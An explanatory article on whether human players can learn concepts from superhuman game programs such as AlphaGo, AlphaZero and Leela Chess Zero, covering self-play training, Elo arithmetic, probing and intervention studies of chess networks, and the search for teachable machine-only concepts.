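# Can people learn new ideas from superhuman game programs?

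## What does a program learn by playing against itself?

An engine is a program that plays or evaluates positions in a game such as chess or Go. In 1997 the chess engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and engines have since become far stronger than any human player. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, meaning that it improved by playing against copies of itself, without using any human games. If a program learns a game this way and plays it better than anyone, its play may contain ideas that no person has had. Researchers and players have been trying to find out whether it does, and whether people can learn those ideas.

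Older chess engines were built from human ideas. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces their design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each position. People wrote the evaluation function. Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016, scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a weight that its developers had tuned partly by hand. It examined 70 million positions a second. Most of its advantage over people came from applying their own chess knowledge far faster than they could.

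That design worked badly in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Go programs began to improve in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only selected continuations. This method brought them to strong amateur level, and AlphaGo later added neural networks to it.

### From human games to self-play

DeepMind trained one of the networks in the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and its training also began with human games.

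AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it started from random play, using a single network whose only input was the stones on the board. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the program was stronger because it was not limited by human knowledge.

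The 100–0 result alone does not prove that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a fairer comparison from the same research, the team trained a second network of identical design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-play network did, yet the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's advantage therefore came from something other than better imitation of experts.

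AlphaZero generalizes the same method. "Without human knowledge" is slightly too strong a description, because the developers supplied the rules, a network shaped to the board's grid, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length, but they gave the program no advice on how to play well.

### One round of training

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the self-play procedure in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It trains a policy-value network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

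Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has so far neglected:

U = c × p × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

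Here *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the value to update the average for each move on the path. After 800 simulations, the program calculates each move's share of the visits. These shares, written π, are the move probabilities that the search recommends. The program uses them to pick its next move at random, then repeats the process for the other side. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it might still try a move the network rates poorly.

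When the game ends, the rules supply the result *z*, again −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters so as to reduce an error, the loss, over positions from such games:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value for a position towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards each move's share of the search's visits. The third keeps the parameters θ from growing too large, and the constant *c′* sets its weight. Suppose the network gave a rook move a probability of 0.05 and the search gave it 480 of 800 visits. The move's share is 0.6, so training raises its probability from 0.05 towards 0.6. If the network also valued the position at +0.3 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and training lowers the value of that position and others like it.

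The next games use the updated network. The loop makes progress because a search of 800 simulations usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess that move at once, so the next search starts from a better guess. For chess, DeepMind repeated this over 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects accounts from the people involved, describes self-play as millions of very small discoveries, each building on the earlier ones.

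### How to measure playing strength

Comparisons between programs usually rest on the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player with a lead of *d* points the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, so E is 1/1.65, or about 0.61. The stronger player can expect about 61 points from 100 games. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters looked for those concepts by comparing two versions of the program 75 points apart. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the expected score as 0.68. By the standard formula, that would require a lead of about 131 points, so the two versions were closer in strength than 0.68 implies.

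AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of only about 100 rating points. The lead is this small despite the lack of losses because draws are so common in top-level chess that they narrow the gaps between ratings.

### Rediscoveries, and move 37

Much of what the programs found was already familiar to human players. During its training, AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings and played each often. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that Go professionals use, along with the basic ideas of life and death, influence and territory. It learned late about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that people learn in their first lessons. It eventually came to prefer corner variations that, according to Silver and colleagues, were previously unknown.

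The most famous case of an apparently new idea is older than either program. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that Go players suspected a mistake by the operator who placed the stones. In DeepMind's London office, people spent an hour or two debating what the plan might be. AlphaGo won the game. Silver considers the move to have been outside human knowledge at the time and to have since become part of it.

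AlphaGo's move 37 shows that a program can choose, in a serious game, a move that experts first take for a blunder and later accept as good. Its rarity proves less than people often assume. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, but gave the same figure for a move Lee himself played, the 78th of the fourth game, which helped him to his only win. Move 37 also did not come from self-play alone, since this version of AlphaGo first learned from human games.

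It is also unclear how new the idea behind move 37 was. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz's report for *Wired*, in which Metz allowed that the move might have made sense in another situation. If so, AlphaGo played a known kind of move where no one expected it. A single move also doesn't show when else a player should make one like it. A concept here means a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another player and helps that player solve new positions. Move 37 may well have come from such a concept, but nobody can work out the concept from the move alone.

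### Three sources of superhuman strength

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, lists three possible sources of a program's superhuman strength: sheer computation, a new way of reasoning with ideas people already have, and knowledge people don't have. Only the first is inherently out of reach for people, because no one can examine tens of thousands of positions a second.

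AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have directed the search to better positions. Tests of AlphaGo Zero give less support to the idea that the network holds knowledge people lack. Silver and colleagues ran its network without any search, always playing the move with the highest probability, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the complete program. That is lower than the ratings of both the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui (3,144) and the later one that beat Lee (3,739).

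The bare network, with no look-ahead, came within 90 points of a program that had used a search on 176 graphics processors to beat a professional. The network must therefore contain a great deal of Go knowledge. But the complete program is 2,130 points stronger than the bare network only when it searches, and a person who somehow absorbed everything in the network would still lack that search. The two contributions can't simply be added, since a search guided by a poor network would be weak. Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat the whole gap between AlphaGo Zero and the best human players as a measure of what people could learn from it.

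Schut and colleagues use sets to compare what people know, H, with what the machine knows, M. The overlap, M∩H, includes common chess openings. H−M is what only people know. A player who steers a tired opponent into a long endgame uses this kind of knowledge, which AlphaZero had no occasion to acquire because it played only against itself. M−H is what only the machine knows. Schut and colleagues include in it both new ideas and new ways of using known ones, and their leading example is move 37. Under that definition, the move can count whether the shoulder hit was a new idea or an old one in a new place.

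The boundary between M−H and M∩H also moves over time. If Silver is right that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now ordinary Go knowledge, it has passed from M−H into M∩H. The boundary also depends on whose knowledge counts as H, since a grandmaster may already know an idea that is new to a club player. A search for machine-only knowledge in chess therefore has to compare its findings with what the best living players know.

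### Layers and activations

If a program has machine-only knowledge, the natural place to look for it is the network, which is a series of layers. The input to AlphaZero's chess network is a list of 7,616 numbers, arranged as 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. The grids record where each kind of piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions, along with castling rights and a few other facts that the rules require. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using its parameters as weights, and passes the resulting numbers, called its activations, to the next layer.

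The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every position, so they show how the network has processed that position. The 19th layer has 16,384 activations. After that layer, the network splits into two branches. One outputs probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The other narrows to 64 numbers, widens to 256, and outputs a single number, the value.

None of the 16,384 numbers has a label such as "exposed king" or "strong knight". Training rewarded the network only for matching the search and predicting results, so the numbers need not correspond to quantities a person would recognise. A chess player who looked at the list would learn nothing from it, even if it contained the very idea they lacked.

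### Getting an answer and learning

Schut and colleagues observe that people have mostly used chess engines to analyse specific positions. A player enters a position and reads off the best move and an evaluation. Some people have also studied AlphaZero's games for recurring patterns, such as its frequent pawn advances at the edge of the board. But they describe what they find using ideas they already have, and may overlook whatever does not fit.

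An engine's answer applies to one position. A player has learned from the engine only if they later play better without it, in positions they have never checked with it. Someone can consult the strongest program every day, copy its opening moves correctly, and still not know what to play as soon as an opponent leaves the prepared line.

Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, said the program had made him a better player and let him see things he had not seen before. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites a *Wired* report that his world ranking had risen from 633 to around 300 by March 2016. This is one player's account, and a ranking can rise for many reasons, but later research has looked for the same change among Go players as a group. To distinguish learning from mere access to good answers, researchers have to test players without the engine, on positions they have not seen,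 and compare the results with their earlier performance.

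## What form does the program's knowledge take?

Whether people can learn what a program knows, and how easily, depends on the form its knowledge takes. When a program finds a better move than a grandmaster would, it may be giving a familiar concept a different weight, combining familiar concepts in a new way, or responding to a feature of the position that people have no name for. The move could also come from a judgement spread over so many parameters that it has no short description, or from a search whose result holds only for that position. One move may involve several of these.

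### Five possible forms

Every chess player knows that pieces are valuable and that an exposed king is in danger, but players differ over how many pawns to give up to expose the enemy king. If a program gives up more than grandmasters would and still wins, it has their concepts but weighs them differently. Move 37 may be an example of different weighting in Go. Pressing a stone down from the fifth line concedes territory near the edge in return for influence over the centre, a trade-off every Go player already considers. A coach can explain a change in weighting in a sentence, but a player needs many examples to learn how much weight to give each concept.

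*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of combined concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that follows AlphaZero's method. The researchers trained simpler components to reproduce what each layer of Leela's network does while using only a few units, called features, at a time. One feature responds to squares next to the enemy king where the queen could give check with support along a diagonal. This combination is a common mating pattern. A program could contain a less familiar one, and a learner who already knew the parts would only have to learn when to combine them.

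Another of Leela's features, for which players have no word, marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. Lin and colleagues found that 98.3% of the squares where the feature was active matched this description. But the feature was active on only 39.5% of the squares that matched, so it probably responds to something narrower. They could not interpret some other features at all. A person might still learn a nameless feature from well-chosen examples, as people recognise faces they cannot describe.

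Knowledge may also be spread across many parts of the network. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, three features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carried the information that a bishop controlled a certain square. When several features carry the same information, disabling one of them has little effect on the output. The fact about the bishop can still be stated briefly, but a judgement that Black is slightly ahead in a quiet Go position could rest on thousands of small contributions, with no useful summary. Nobody could explain such a judgement, although a player might learn some of it by guessing the program's evaluation of many positions and checking the answers.

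A search might find that a sacrifice wins because of a detail nine moves later, but that it would lose if one pawn were one square further forward. An endgame table, which lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces, consists entirely of answers like this. A player can memorise such an answer, but it is not a concept because it does not help with any other position.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

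McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested how much of what chess players know is present in AlphaZero's network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They used probes, simple models that learn to predict a known concept from a network's activations.

For this purpose they treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, the rule for the bishop pair gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour and 0 otherwise. They took many rules from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it.

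A probe multiplies each of a layer's 16,384 activations *z* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, together with a constant *b*. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|w|

where *c* is the true value of the concept. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its sum into a probability. The network itself does not change. McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every concept at each of 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

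They scored probes for numerical concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. They also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random parameters. If those probes had scored just as well, the concept would have been easy to compute without anything AlphaZero had learned.

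Many concepts passed this test, including whether the player is in check, whether the player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens mate in one. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that even Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its terms, reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. For many concepts, test scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after the tenth.

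Some concepts did not fit this pattern. Probes for mate threats kept improving through the later layers. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats did best in an early layer and much worse near the end. A few concepts were almost impossible to predict from any layer, and low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the penalty on weights, since a board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs more activations to track them.

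They also fitted a weighted sum of human concepts to the network's value *v* to measure how the concepts relate to it. When the only concepts were differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights after 128,000 training steps approached the piece values that beginners learn. When they used six broader concepts from Stockfish, material and space had a measurable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 steps.

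Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by reading games between successive versions, before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which he attributed to a better understanding of material. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one against the 32,000-step version, mainly through a better understanding of king safety. By 128,000 steps the program could judge which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted sacrificed material, defended and won.

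### What the probes left unexplained

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which works without a list of concepts. Each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares. The method finds a small set of patterns, called factors, that can be added in varying amounts, but never subtracted, to approximately reproduce those activations. The researchers used 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, which gave them 720 to inspect.

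The researchers interpreted some factors by drawing them on the board. One shows the player's possible diagonal moves, up to three squares away in the first layer and farther in later ones. A factor in the third layer counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square. Another appears to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. But most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. They may include knowledge that only the machine has, but the preprint also gives more ordinary possibilities: the researchers may have used the wrong number of factors (36), or the activations in later layers may no longer correspond to the squares on which they were drawn.

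### Openings and chance

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is higher when choices are more evenly divided. The untrained network treated all 20 legal first moves almost equally, giving an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, entropy had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves. Human games recorded between 1400 and 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits.

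McGrath and colleagues do not know the reason for this difference. The human record mostly covers fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner. Random noise in its training games also gives every move some chance of being played. The change was abrupt. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the combined probability of Black's four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from about 20% to 80%.

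Separate training runs did not always agree. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move: a knight move called the Berlin defence and a pawn move to a6. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, but many experts now consider the two equally good. Two of four runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. A player who studied only one of these networks could easily mistake an accident of training for a discovery about chess. Agreement between independent runs is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a high probability from any one network.

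### Why a successful probe is not enough

A high probe score means that a layer contains information about a concept in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses that information to choose a move. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. If exposed kings usually go with missing pawns, a probe for exposed kings could score well by detecting the missing pawns. Testing it on new positions from the same kind of games would not reveal the mistake.

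McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation, and one of their results illustrates the difference. Stockfish's imbalance term scores how well each side's pieces work as a set. Probes could predict imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance had almost no weight in predicting the network's value. The early layers therefore contained information that apparently played no direct part in the evaluation.

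The usual remedy is to change the concept and see whether the output changes. The preprint explains why this is hard in chess. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of the rook's reach would leave the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination of numbers that no real position would, and the network's response may then be meaningless.

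Low probe scores are also ambiguous, because Stockfish's measure of threats includes its developers' opinion of how serious each threat is. If a probe predicts that measure badly, the network may not compute threats, or it may compute them but weight them differently than Stockfish does.

### Look-ahead without search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on activations in Leela's network to find out whether, with its search switched off, it works out future moves or relies only on how the current position looks. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each side's turns are counted separately.

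The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the original solution. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, replacing any other single square had a much smaller effect. If the network relied only on the first move's appearance, the third move's landing square should have had no special importance.

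Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network. The Probe and interventions together are much stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe alone. This evidence applies to difficult puzzles that the network gets right, and the researchers do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

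*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes for the seventh move were weak, though better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz also found signs that the network represents more than one line of play. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other. The mechanism varied with the type of position, for example with whether the opponent immediately captures the piece that just moved.

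Some of what looks like a network's intuition is therefore a short calculation. People already calculate this far ahead, but a player could learn from the network which moves are worth calculating. Neither study tried to teach this.

### Do engines just apply human principles more consistently?

Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games by hand for their book *Game Changer* (2019). In one pattern they describe, AlphaZero advances a rook's pawn towards the enemy king, where the pawn takes away escape squares and remains a threat for many moves. They also describe how AlphaZero gives up material to make its own pieces more active or to restrict the opponent's. Human players had used all these ideas before, so the lesson was mainly to give them more weight, by using them more often and in more kinds of position. This is consistent with the probe results, which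 showed that Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

Some people conclude that engines mostly follow the principles good players already know, only more consistently. Much evidence suggests that the principles overlap. AlphaZero arrived at familiar openings and piece values without training on human games, and Kramnik could describe its progress in ordinary chess language. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many features in another chess network, Maia-3, correspond to forks, pins and other standard tactics. This is weaker evidence, because the Maia networks are trained to imitate human players. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a component of Maia-3 that suppresses "aimless" knight moves, an idea players would recognise although it has no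 standard name.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) describes a way to look for the same overlap in Go. Researchers collected 10,000 games with written commentary and used probes to relate terms in the comments to the networks' activations. They could then study ideas such as *sente* (holding the initiative), which players use constantly but define only loosely.

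All these methods are biased towards finding human ideas, however, because people supplied the lists of concepts and the words for describing features. McGrath and colleagues conclude from the levelling-off after layer ten that their concepts mostly describe the earlier half of the network. Human principles also conflict, as when keeping material competes with attacking an exposed king, so almost any move fits some principle after the fact. Even if AlphaZero follows human principles, that doesn't explain how it chooses between them, and much of its extra skill may lie in that choice. Kramnik's comparison of the later versions suggests this, since he credited the stronger one with recognising which attacks would work.

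Consistency is also a poor explanation of the difference in strength. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. In 87.3% of these the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working, but late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

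To test whether this preference for safety was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong, though it also failed some it had previously solved. This suggests that the network had been applying a sound human principle too readily in the positions it got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues ran the intervention on only one version of Leela and have not worked out exactly how the network implements the preference.

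Lin and colleagues found a starker case in a newer Leela network. In a position where White could give checkmate in one move, the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When they removed a white pawn irrelevant to the mate, the mating move's probability rose to 91.7%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence.

Leela usually corrects such mistakes when its search is switched on. Sandmann and colleagues tested their puzzles with the search that Leela uses in training, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. In these positions, the full program plays better than its network alone because it has calculated that this particular sacrifice works despite the general rule. A player could memorise that line but would have to calculate again in the next position.

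## How can a concept without a human name be found in the network?

A probe is trained on labelled positions, so it cannot find a concept that nobody has described. Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's own choices instead. When the program prefers one line of play to another, they assume that a concept explains the preference and look for a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector, that separates the two lines. Most of the vectors found this way are useless, so the researchers keep only those that pass two tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero must be able to learn from the concept, and AlphaZero's games must represent it better than grandmasters' games do.

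### Choosing positions and lines

The team began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. The trained program always makes the same moves on the same hardware, so they started the games from different positions in an encyclopedia of openings. They then compared the final network with one saved after 512,000 training steps, which was 75 rating points weaker, and kept 3,974 positions in which the two preferred different moves. If the final network's move is better, AlphaZero probably learned the reason for it late in training, when it was already very strong. But if the two moves are equally good, the preference may be an accident of training, as with Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez.

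For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line it rated best with one it had examined and rejected. The best line was five or ten moves long, counting each side's turns separately. In one example, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook and press the attack, but AlphaZero's preferred line starts by withdrawing the queen to the back rank, and White then regroups on the other side of the board. A rejected line might start with the rook capture.

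The rejected line had to be clearly worse. The preprint by Schut and colleagues requires a gap of at least 0.20 in the estimated value, 10% in the number of visits, or both. Values run from −1 to +1, so a gap of 0.20 equals 10 points over 100 games. The rule excludes pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally.

### From a preferred line to a vector

The researchers put every position from both lines through the network and record the activations of one layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after *t* moves of the rejected one. A concept vector *w* has one weight for each activation, and w·z is the weighted sum, as in a probe. The researchers choose the weights by solving this problem:

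minimise Σ|w| subject to w·z⁺ₜ ≥ w·z⁻ₜ for every *t* up to the end of the line

The inequalities require the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising Σ|w| leaves most weights at zero, as the penalty in the probes does. Schut and colleagues want a sparse solution because they think a unit of knowledge should contain nothing irrelevant.

The full method also compares the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it later. Each comparison adds inequalities, so fewer vectors satisfy them all, and a vector is less likely to mix several concepts. The network's input represents each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the researchers used every position to look for concepts that concern both players and every second position to look for concepts that concern only one.

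Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. This gives no new directions, because changing the sign of every weight turns a solution of one problem into a solution of the other. It does affect the interpretation, since a vector may represent something AlphaZero plays for or something it plays to avoid.

Taken literally, the printed formula has a useless solution. If every weight is zero, both sides of every inequality are zero, so all the inequalities hold, and no other vector has a smaller sum of weights. The appendix to the preprint repeats the inequality and names the software that solved it, but does not explain how the team ruled out the zero vector. The standard remedy is to require a margin:

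w·(z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1

Any positive margin would do. Doubling it doubles the weights without changing the direction of the vector.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, −1) after one move and (1, 0.5) after two. With a margin of 1, the weights *a* and *b* must satisfy

2a − b ≥ 1

a + 0.5b ≥ 1

while |a| + |b| is as small as possible. The solution is (1, 0), which puts the preferred line ahead by 2 after one move and by 1 after two. Raising *b* above zero would allow *a* to fall by only half as much, so the total would grow. The vector (0.8, 0.4) also satisfies both inequalities and is shorter in the ordinary geometric sense, but its weights add up to 1.2. Minimising the sum of the weights therefore gives a vector that uses one activation, where minimising its length would have used both.

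Finding a vector that fits the lines from a single starting position is not yet evidence of a concept. Those lines give at most a few dozen inequalities, while the vector has 16,384 weights to adjust, one for each activation in layer 19. With that many weights, some vector will almost always satisfy the inequalities, even if the reason for AlphaZero's choice applies to no other position.

### Tests on known concepts

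To check that the method can recover real concepts, the team tried it on ones that people had already labelled. For the presence of a piece, they compared positions containing the piece with the same positions without it. For strategic themes such as open files and knight outposts, they used a published collection of puzzles and compared AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines. They then counted how often the inequalities held in examples they had not used to find the vector. For a vector with no relevant information, the inequalities should hold about half the time.

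In layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for pieces, 92% for strategic themes and almost always for openings. For concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function, the average was 76%. The method did better on terms that describe one side than on terms that compare the two. Vectors for the mobility of White's or Black's pieces were right in every test, but vectors for the difference in mobility were right only 70–80% of the time. This is a significant weakness, because judging a chess position largely means comparing the two sides.

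For pieces, about ten examples were often enough to come close to the accuracy reached with the full set, and for strategic themes 10 to 25 were enough. Needing so few examples matters because an unknown concept doesn't come with a large collection of them.

The researchers also tested whether a vector affects AlphaZero's moves. They replaced a layer's activations *z* with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖w‖)w

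where ‖z‖ is the length of *z*, *α* sets the strength of the change and *β* sets the length of the added vector relative to *z*. They then counted how often the network chose a correct move in the strategic puzzles. Amplifying a concept could improve the network's play in puzzles on that theme, and vectors that had been more accurate in the first test produced larger gains.

The best value of *β* was 0.01. With *α* at 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as they were, so the shrinking alone could change the chosen move. But the activations shrink by the same amount whichever vector is added, so this does not readily explain why the better vectors helped more. The preprint reports this experiment only for the labelled strategic themes, so it is not direct evidence that AlphaZero uses the unnamed concepts.

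### Teaching a weaker version of AlphaZero

A vector found from one position may not work in any other. To test this, Schut and colleagues searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes of each candidate concept. A position is a prototype if the vector scores AlphaZero's preferred line at least as high as a rejected line at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set.

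The teacher was the final version of AlphaZero, and the student was an earlier one. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest saved version whose favourite move agreed with the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. Such a student can play chess but presumably lacks the concept. It never sees the vector. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between its move probabilities and the teacher's:

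loss = Σ π(teacher) × log(π(teacher)/π(student))

The sum covers every move in every teaching prototype. Suppose the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is about 0.83. If the student's probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.09. The researchers then measured how often the student's most probable move matched the teacher's in the test prototypes, and they called the improvement the concept's teachability.

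A weak student might improve after studying any positions labelled with AlphaZero's moves, so the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions. According to the preprint's appendix, they chose these with a random vector. This is a useful control because even a meaningless vector has "prototypes". If each of five inequalities had an independent 50% chance of holding, about one position in 32 would satisfy them all, or roughly 940 out of 30,000.

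In the published examples, students that studied a concept's prototypes learned to solve the test prototypes faster than students that studied random positions. After 50 passes through the teaching set, the first group reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The students had not seen the test positions, so they could not have memorised the answers.

But students taught with prototypes improved more than students taught with random positions even when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may have been better training material in general, so the concept may not account for all of the improvement. The student in these examples was also weak. It had only 16,000 training steps, a stage at which Kramnik judged that AlphaZero still had much to learn about material, so an idea that helped it may be one that every grandmaster already knows.

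This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues give that figure together with the rule for choosing a student, and they do not say in the preprint how much a student had to improve for a concept to pass. So it is unclear how many concepts failed because students could not learn them and how many failed because no saved version met the 20% limit.

### Does AlphaZero's network respond differently to human games?

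Schut and colleagues looked for signs of machine-only knowledge by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They put both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

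| Positions from | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

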